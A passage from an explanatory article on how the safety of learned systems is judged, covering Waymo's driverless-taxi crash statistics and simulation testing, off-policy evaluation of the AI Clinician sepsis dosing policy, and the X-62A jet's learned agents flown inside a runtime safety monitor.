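The aircraft proofs relied on a simple model of how two aircraft move. Nobody has a comparable model of a city street, with its pedestrians, roadworks and police officers directing traffic, so the evidence for driverless cars comes mainly from crash counts and simulation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the largest public crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to its Safety Impact page.

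### How much of the driving is learned

Waymo described its design in a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. Large neural networks, which the company calls a foundation model, interpret the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. Smaller networks trained to imitate the large ones run in the vehicle, and a separate layer there checks each path before the car follows it. Learning therefore affects the car's driving decisions as well as its perception.

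Waymo publishes its mileage by area, a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, and the data behind its human benchmark, so outsiders can recompute the crash rates. Before approving a new software version, Waymo tests it against internal acceptance criteria and reviews a safety case, but it describes this process only in outline.

### Comparing the taxis with human drivers

The newest figures cover all 271.3 million miles. They count every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

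| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because denser areas have more crashes. It also raises the any-injury figure, because a federal agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

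The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 observed. For a count of 3, the exact 95% confidence interval under a Poisson model (the usual model for rare, independent events) runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo marks a case "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time, and a late report that added one serious crash would raise the count by a third.

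The reductions also vary by type of crash. An earlier study by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. In the newest data, front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, and they make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Companies had to report even scrapes that most human drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They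 answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the incidents, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, which gives a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

Estimates from smaller subsets of these data are much less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Critics sometimes ask whether cautious robot drivers are rear-ended more often. Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a rate 40% lower than the human rate, but the interval for the ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, based on three crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is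 too wide to support any conclusion.

Teoh and colleagues say the main limitation of their study may be the subjective reading of the crash accounts. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The mileage figures come from Waymo, and other companies do not publish enough mileage data for the researchers to calculate rates for them.

Both comparisons favour the taxis, but they use very different human baselines. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, since the IIHS team averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weighted the dense parts more heavily. Even with the figures less favourable to the taxis, 0.67 for the taxis and 1.27 for people, the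 taxis' rate is 47% lower.

Another objection is that the taxis are more modern than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo's taxis with recent-model cars driven by humans. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

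### Miles without a failure

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far would be enough in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability $r$ on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

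$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

If the car does drive $n$ miles without a fatal crash, we can rule out a rate of $r$ or higher at 95% confidence once this chance is down to 0.05. That gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

At the paper's US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $n$ is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

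Waymo has now driven almost that far, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. One fatal crash raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads.

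Measuring a rate takes more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Estimating a fatal crash rate to within 20% requires about 96 fatal crashes, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. More common outcomes need far less driving. At the benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, $3/r$ is only 14 million miles. This is why Waymo can make a strong claim about serious injuries but not about deaths alone.

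### What a software update does to the count

The formula assumes $r$ is constant, but Waymo's total pools many software versions. If an update might change the failure rate, the count should strictly restart from zero. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four longest-running areas. At that pace, 14 million miles take a month and 275 million take about 18 months, by which time the software would have changed again.

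Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often pool systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the fleet has performed so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the next release. Suppose one version ran for nine weeks at two million miles a week and was as dangerous as the average human driver. It would cause about four serious crashes, but the overall reduction would still be about 88%, down from 95%.

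One compromise is to give old miles partial weight. Actuaries do this when they price a new risk using claims from similar ones, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies the idea to fleets whose operating conditions change. The weight is hard to justify when an update breaks one part of the policy's behaviour but leaves most of it unchanged.

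### Simulating rare crashes

Developers update the software before any one version has driven enough miles to show that it is safe, so they rely on simulation and closed tracks to test each version. Scenario testing puts the policy in chosen situations, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. To convert a pass rate over chosen scenarios into a crash rate, testers would need to know how often each scenario occurs and which ones they have missed.

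The direct way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate ordinary trips and count. Let $p$ be the distribution of trips in the simulator, and let $1_A(x)$ equal 1 if trip $x$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If the true crash probability is $\mu$, the fraction of $n$ trips that crash has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}.$$

For $\mu$ of one in a million and a standard error of 10%, $n$ must be 100 million runs.

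Importance sampling needs far fewer. It draws trips from another distribution $q$, in which dangerous situations are common, and gives each crash a weight that corrects for this:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1_A(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the policy crashes on one in 100 of those trips and never otherwise. The crash probability is then one in a million per trip. If we simulate a cut-in on half of all trips, one run in 200 ends in a crash. Weighting each crash by $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ keeps the average estimate at one in a million, and a 10% standard error takes about 20,000 runs.

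The method can also underestimate the risk without any warning. Say the policy also crashes whenever it meets a mattress on the road, which happens on one trip in a million, and the testers did not think to make mattresses more common. The true risk is now two in a million, but 20,000 runs will almost certainly contain no mattress, so the estimate stays near one in a million and its standard error looks small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) addresses this problem with a method designed to give a reliable upper bound on the probability instead of an exact value.

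If $q$ changes what the surrounding cars do at every step, a run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. On long trips with hundreds of steps, these products vary so much that a few runs determine most of the average. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses methods resembling reinforcement learning to find good sampling distributions for such sequences.

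In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tackled the same problem by training simulated background cars to challenge the car under test. Almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful and useless for learning how to cause crashes, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The trained cars depart from normal driving only at critical moments, so most of the ratios in the weight equal one. The team then drove a real automated car on test tracks in Michigan, with simulated traffic fed into its software. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extended the approach by adapting the test traffic to the particular car.

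### What a simulator has to share with the road

The weights correct for the difference between $q$ and $p$, but not for an error in $p$. If dangerous cut-ins really happen on one trip in 5,000, the true risk in the first example is twice the estimate, and more runs won't reduce that error.

*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The estimate doesn't account for perception errors, because the planner received perfect information about its surroundings. It could also be too high if the simulated traffic is more dangerous than real traffic. One useful check is whether the simulated human drivers crash about as often as real drivers, and in the same ways.

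A developer who wants credit for simulated miles has to show that the simulator matches reality in several ways. Simulated road users must do dangerous things as often as real ones do, and they must respond realistically to the taxi, since each side's actions affect the other's. Simulated sensors and brakes must behave like the real ones. Testers can check some of this by staging the same encounter on a track and in the simulator. The match is hardest to establish for rare events, because there is the least real data on them.

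### The school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Georgia passed a stopped bus while students were getting off. The regulator thought similar earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the feature sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing the predictor and the feature separately might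 not have revealed it. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

These incidents do not appear in the crash tables because nobody was hit. Twelve citations in about seven weeks, at two million miles a week, come to roughly 0.9 per million miles, but that rate does not show how often a taxi passes a stopped school bus when it meets one. Measuring that would require counting the encounters.

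Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had followed in November. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes another on 12 January 2026. This time the taxi stopped and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which supports Waymo's point about human drivers. The incident also shows that testing the policy alone can miss failures, because remote staff are part of the system.

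*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo's fix for the school bus violations. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and is not a finding that it failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total and the number of bus encounters, outsiders can't work out whether the fix reduced the rate of incidents.

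Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show whether the company's cars are safe on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three taxis had entered a construction closure near Burlingame. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, then reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

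### Different readings of the same record

Waymo concludes that it is already making roads safer where it operates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the federal data too poor for monitoring a large expansion.

Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not alone make a deployment "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo also separates the claim that its vehicles crash less than humans from the claim that a release is safe enough, which it addresses in its safety case.

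Other critics argue that average harm is not the only measure of safety. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen argue that safety also includes keeping to legal and ethical constraints. On this view, driving past a stopped school bus is a safety failure even if no child is in the road. Someone who cares only about total injuries could accept some of these failures in exchange for 841 fewer injury crashes. Both sides still need to know whether the past record will hold on new roads and with new software.

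### How the standards combine the evidence

The main road-vehicle standards call for an argument based on several kinds of evidence and set no required mileage. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, for example when a network gives the wrong output for a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers test the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The school-bus fault was an unknown hazard until Waymo's field monitoring found it.

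UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a full safety case, an independent assessment of it, and indicators that show whether its claims still hold once the cars are in use. One claim might be that the taxis stay stopped for school buses, with scenario tests as evidence and violations per encounter as the indicator. Passing a stopped school bus would then count against the claim even without a crash. Neither standard is specific to reinforcement learning, for which researchers have proposed separate safety arguments.

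The UN has taken a similar approach. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a companion global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion text requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, document a safety case, monitor their vehicles after deployment, and test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Draft guidance for both texts covers how to show that a simulation is credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold.

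Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late December 2026, because governments have six months from formal notification to object. It will not bind Waymo in the United States, which is not a party to the agreement behind it. The United States is a party to the agreement behind the companion text, but would have to adopt that text through its own rulemaking. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules as a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

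## Sepsis treatment: judging a policy from records of other decisions

Waymo's crash record comes from its own cars, but a hospital can't collect the same kind of record for an untested treatment policy without putting patients at risk. Researchers therefore use records of what doctors did to try to estimate how patients would have fared if the policy had chosen their treatment. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends drug doses for sepsis.

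Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors respond with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, while too much fluid or vasopressor can damage them. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give and when.

### How the AI Clinician learned doses

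Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They turned these records into a Markov decision process:

- **States.** They summarised each patient's condition every four hours, for up to 72 hours, using 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 states.
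- **Actions.** Each drug had five dose levels, one of them zero, which gives 25 combinations.
- **Reward.** A patient who survived 90 days earned +100 and a patient who died earned −100, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.
- **Transitions.** They counted how often each action led from one state to another. They dropped transitions seen fewer than five times, to keep the policy to treatments that doctors had used fairly often.

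Solving this process gives a table with one recommended pair of doses for each state. Anyone can read the table, and there is no neural network to verify. The hard part is finding out whether the doses are good.

The researchers built 500 such models from different clusterings and kept the one that appeared to guarantee the best score on held-back Boston data. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals, where they had to use death in hospital as the outcome. The estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

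The estimate of 84.5 is suspiciously good. Ignoring the small discount, a policy under which a fraction $m$ of patients die has a value of $100 - 200m$, so 84.5 corresponds to about 8% of patients dying. The actual hospital mortality of these patients was 16.4%. For the estimate to be right, the policy would have to roughly halve sepsis deaths by adjusting two familiar drugs. The researchers themselves report that every new sepsis treatment of the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce mortality.

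### How few records count

Estimating a new policy's value from decisions made under an old one is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance sampling, which the taxi testers used to correct for simulating too many dangerous trips. Here it gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. If $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy and $\pi_e$ the new one, patient $n$ gets the weight

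$$w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the estimated value is the average of $w_n R_n$ over all patients, where $R_n$ is the patient's total reward. The taxi testers chose their own sampling distribution and so knew it exactly. Doctors don't write down the probability of each dose they might have given, so researchers have to estimate $\pi_b$ from the same records.

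If the new policy is deterministic, the top of each ratio is 1 when the doctor gave the recommended dose and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch therefore reduces the whole weight to zero. Suppose doctors match the policy with probability 0.3 at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches throughout is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.0000059,$$

or about 6 in a million. Among 17,083 patients, we should expect 0.1 usable records. The 0.3 is not pessimistic, since the doctors' fluid doses came close to the AI Clinician's suggestion only about 36% of the time, and a full match needs the vasopressor dose to agree as well.

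Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. This keeps every weight above zero, but in the example above, with the doctors' other choices spread evenly, each mismatch still makes a record's weight about 230 times smaller. They also divided by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

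The effective sample size of an estimate is the number of patients who contribute to it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured it for a sepsis policy they had trained on similar Boston records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 were usable. The 25 also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group, because short records contain fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's.

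### The policy of never treating anyone

One way to test an evaluation method is to give it a policy that is obviously bad. Gottesman and colleagues tried a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors, and one of the standard estimators ranked it above both the doctors and the learned policy. The estimator scores such a policy using only the patients who received neither treatment. Doctors leave patients untreated mostly when they are not very ill, so these patients have a low death rate, which gives the policy a good score.

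The AI Clinician's evaluation had the same problem. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a zero-drug policy outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the learned policy could score well for the same reason, because patients who died despite good care count against the doctors but are left out of the policy's score wherever it would have acted differently.

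Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy benefits in this way. They argued that if it did, it would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answer is incomplete because, although the policy's recommendations differ from "never treat", the evaluation could still favour healthier patients among those whose treatment matched the policy.

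The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the policy's is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own policy, and got the same U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. They also got U-shaped curves for random doses and for no treatment. For vasopressors, the three policies were indistinguishable on these plots. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give, so the patients with large gaps are mainly those who received a lot of the drug, and they are the sickest.

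### Causes missing from the records

Doctors respond to things the database doesn't contain, such as how a patient looks or what a surgeon has just said on the phone. Such a factor is a hidden confounder if it affects both the treatment and the outcome, and a larger sample would not remove the bias it causes.

Suppose half the patients in one of the 750 states are gravely ill in a way that only the bedside doctor can see. A drug lowers their risk of death from 60% to 50%, and lowers everyone else's from 10% to 5%. Doctors give it to 90% of the gravely ill and 10% of the others. In the records, 45.5% of treated patients and 15% of untreated patients die. The drug helps both groups, but it appears to triple the death rate, and a policy trained on these records would learn to withhold it.

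Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar in practice, where their learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm chose an option that almost none of them had received. Palmer and colleagues (2019) similarly cautioned that the AI Clinician's advice to give less fluid may reflect an association in the records rather than an effect of the fluid.

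No statistical test can establish that the records include every confounder, so clinicians have to judge whether anything important is missing. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) lists access to all the variables that influence decisions as the first thing to ask about, before the effective sample size and whether the policy will behave as intended on new patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the guidelines.

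How researchers summarise the recorded variables also affects the learned policy. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated a clustering into 100 states from new random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

### The dispute over low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using one-hour steps and records from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They showed a patient whose mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) stayed below the recommended 65 mm Hg for hours while their version recommended no treatment. They blamed the reward, which depends only on survival and not on blood pressure during treatment. They also objected to the original four-hour steps, because if a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the averaged record can make it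 look as if the drug was given to someone with normal pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that results from a different model trained on different patients reveal little about theirs, and that one patient proves nothing. The doctors in the example had also tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. They defended the reward by citing trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but did not help patients, or harmed them. They accepted that four-hour intervals are coarse. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer had chosen it.

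Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Imperial College's press release, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, had sounded more hopeful, but the researchers now described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and called for prospective testing on new patients as they are treated.

### Counting dangerous doses

Some doses are dangerous enough that experts can identify them without estimating survival. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), again including Komorowski and Faisal, applied this approach to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazards from expert opinion and the medical literature, then counted how often each occurred in the Boston records. Pressures are in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to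 how much fluid a patient already has.

| Unsafe dose | Patient's condition | Times the condition arose | Doctors gave the unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 54% |
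| Maximum fluid | Arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

Doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions at 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The original policy would have made 20,079 at the same points, 6.6% fewer. Its advantage was statistically significant for every hazard except the third. The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe dose, chosen by trial and error. The retrained policy would have made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors.

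The doctors' figures probably overstate their mistakes. A patient with a brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure, and some dying patients whose doctors had deliberately stopped treatment probably remained in the data. The comparison is also step-wise, so it tests the policy's recommendations only in situations that doctors' earlier decisions had produced, not in those that the policy's own earlier doses would lead to.

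Retraining left almost 19,000 unsafe recommendations because a penalty only discourages a dose, and the policy will still recommend it if the expected reward is high enough. A separate rule blocking these four doses would eliminate the unsafe recommendations, but it would also block the exceptions that doctors make for good reason.

Festor and colleagues also reported that retraining hardly reduced the policy's estimated value, from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' value was 0. If survival and death still earned +100 and −100, these numbers would mean that the original policy saves nearly everyone and that doctors lose half their patients. The actual 90-day mortality in the 2018 Boston data was 18.9%. The hazard counts are therefore much better evidence than the value estimates. The team called the approach necessary but not sufficient.

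### A narrower question: when to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) used reinforcement learning for a much narrower task. Its policy decides each hour whether to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

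The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, and doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Guidelines suggest roughly 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

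Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for hidden confounding more thoroughly than the AI Clinician's developers had. They looked for an effect on something vasopressin could not plausibly influence, such as whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks. They also calculated the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. It was 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor associated with both vasopressin and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could account for the result.

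Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, consider that only moderately reassuring, because the data lacked obvious possible confounders such as the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They also criticise the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so many small reductions could outweigh a death. Earlier randomized trials found at most a slight effect of vasopressin on mortality, with a relative risk of 0.95 and an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

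### What a randomized trial adds

Randomization deals with hidden confounding. If chance decides who gets which treatment, both groups will have similar numbers of gravely ill patients, whether or not anyone recorded how ill they were. Every patient also counts towards the result, so the effective sample size doesn't collapse.

This would require a large trial. If 40% of patients die under usual care, a 19% reduction in the odds of death would lower that to about 35%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 1,500 patients in each group. The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

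Other trials have tested earlier vasopressin without the software. VASSPR, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, covers 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin early, when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 on the scale used above, and late, at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This weakens the case for starting early as a general policy but does not rule out a benefit from the OVISS rule, which chooses the time for each patient.

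For the AI Clinician, the closest comparison is between less fluid with early vasopressors and more fluid. The ARISE FLUIDS trial randomized patients to one of these two strategies, and Morgenstern (2026) appraises it in *ARISE FLUIDS*. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review written before that appraisal, found that trials had not settled whether generous or restricted early fluids are better, and that most evidence on AI-guided fluids was retrospective.

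A trial of the software would also have to include the doctors, who may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* examined this with 24 patient scenarios and the AI Clinician's suggested doses. Off-policy evaluation of the software alone doesn't measure the joint decision of doctor and software, which determines the treatment the patient receives.

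### Changing the model after approval

A trial tests one version of a policy, and hospitals' treatment habits change. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a dosing policy could easily be such a change.

Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can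 make those changes without a new submission. Changes outside the plan may need one.

A plan for retraining the AI Clinician could limit how often it recommends the four unsafe doses and require every new version to meet that limit on fresh records. Setting a pass mark for survival would be much harder, because an off-policy estimate might rest on a few dozen patients, and running a 3,000-patient trial for every update would remove most of the benefit of having a plan.

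## The X-62A jet: flying a learned agent behind a safety monitor

The teams that flew learned agents in a US fighter jet in 2022 and 2023 sometimes changed the software within a day, whereas retraining a dosing policy could require a new FDA review. The teams could change it that quickly because the agent ran inside an older safety system that stayed the same when the agent changed. This is runtime assurance, like the stopping-distance rule that could cut the corridor robot's motor.

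The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2019. The programme used dogfighting, or close-range air combat, as its test problem. In August 2020 its agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

### From simulation to the aircraft

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, describes agents trained by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day, with the best moving on to harder opponents. The targets for live flight were a kill rate above 90% in offensive matches and a death rate below 10% in defensive ones. Engineers also tested the software on real aircraft hardware before it flew.

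The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California can program to handle like other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), software from four teams flew it against simulated opponents in December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 flights that month across DARPA's ACE programme and its own programme on longer-range combat. Engineers could switch agents in minutes.

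Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 ACE test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) places those flights between December 2022 and September 2023. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that all 21 came before the dogfights against a human pilot.

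Those dogfights took place in September 2023 against an ordinary F-16. The X-62A flew defensively at first and later met the other jet nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Officials have not said who won.

DARPA reported "some differences" between simulation and flight but no major issues. Other accounts give two examples. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so developers added structural limits before the live flights. Test pilots also found that an agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a range-dependent limit on closing speed, and engineers built it into training. Both were validation problems, because the original training setup left out something that mattered in a real jet.

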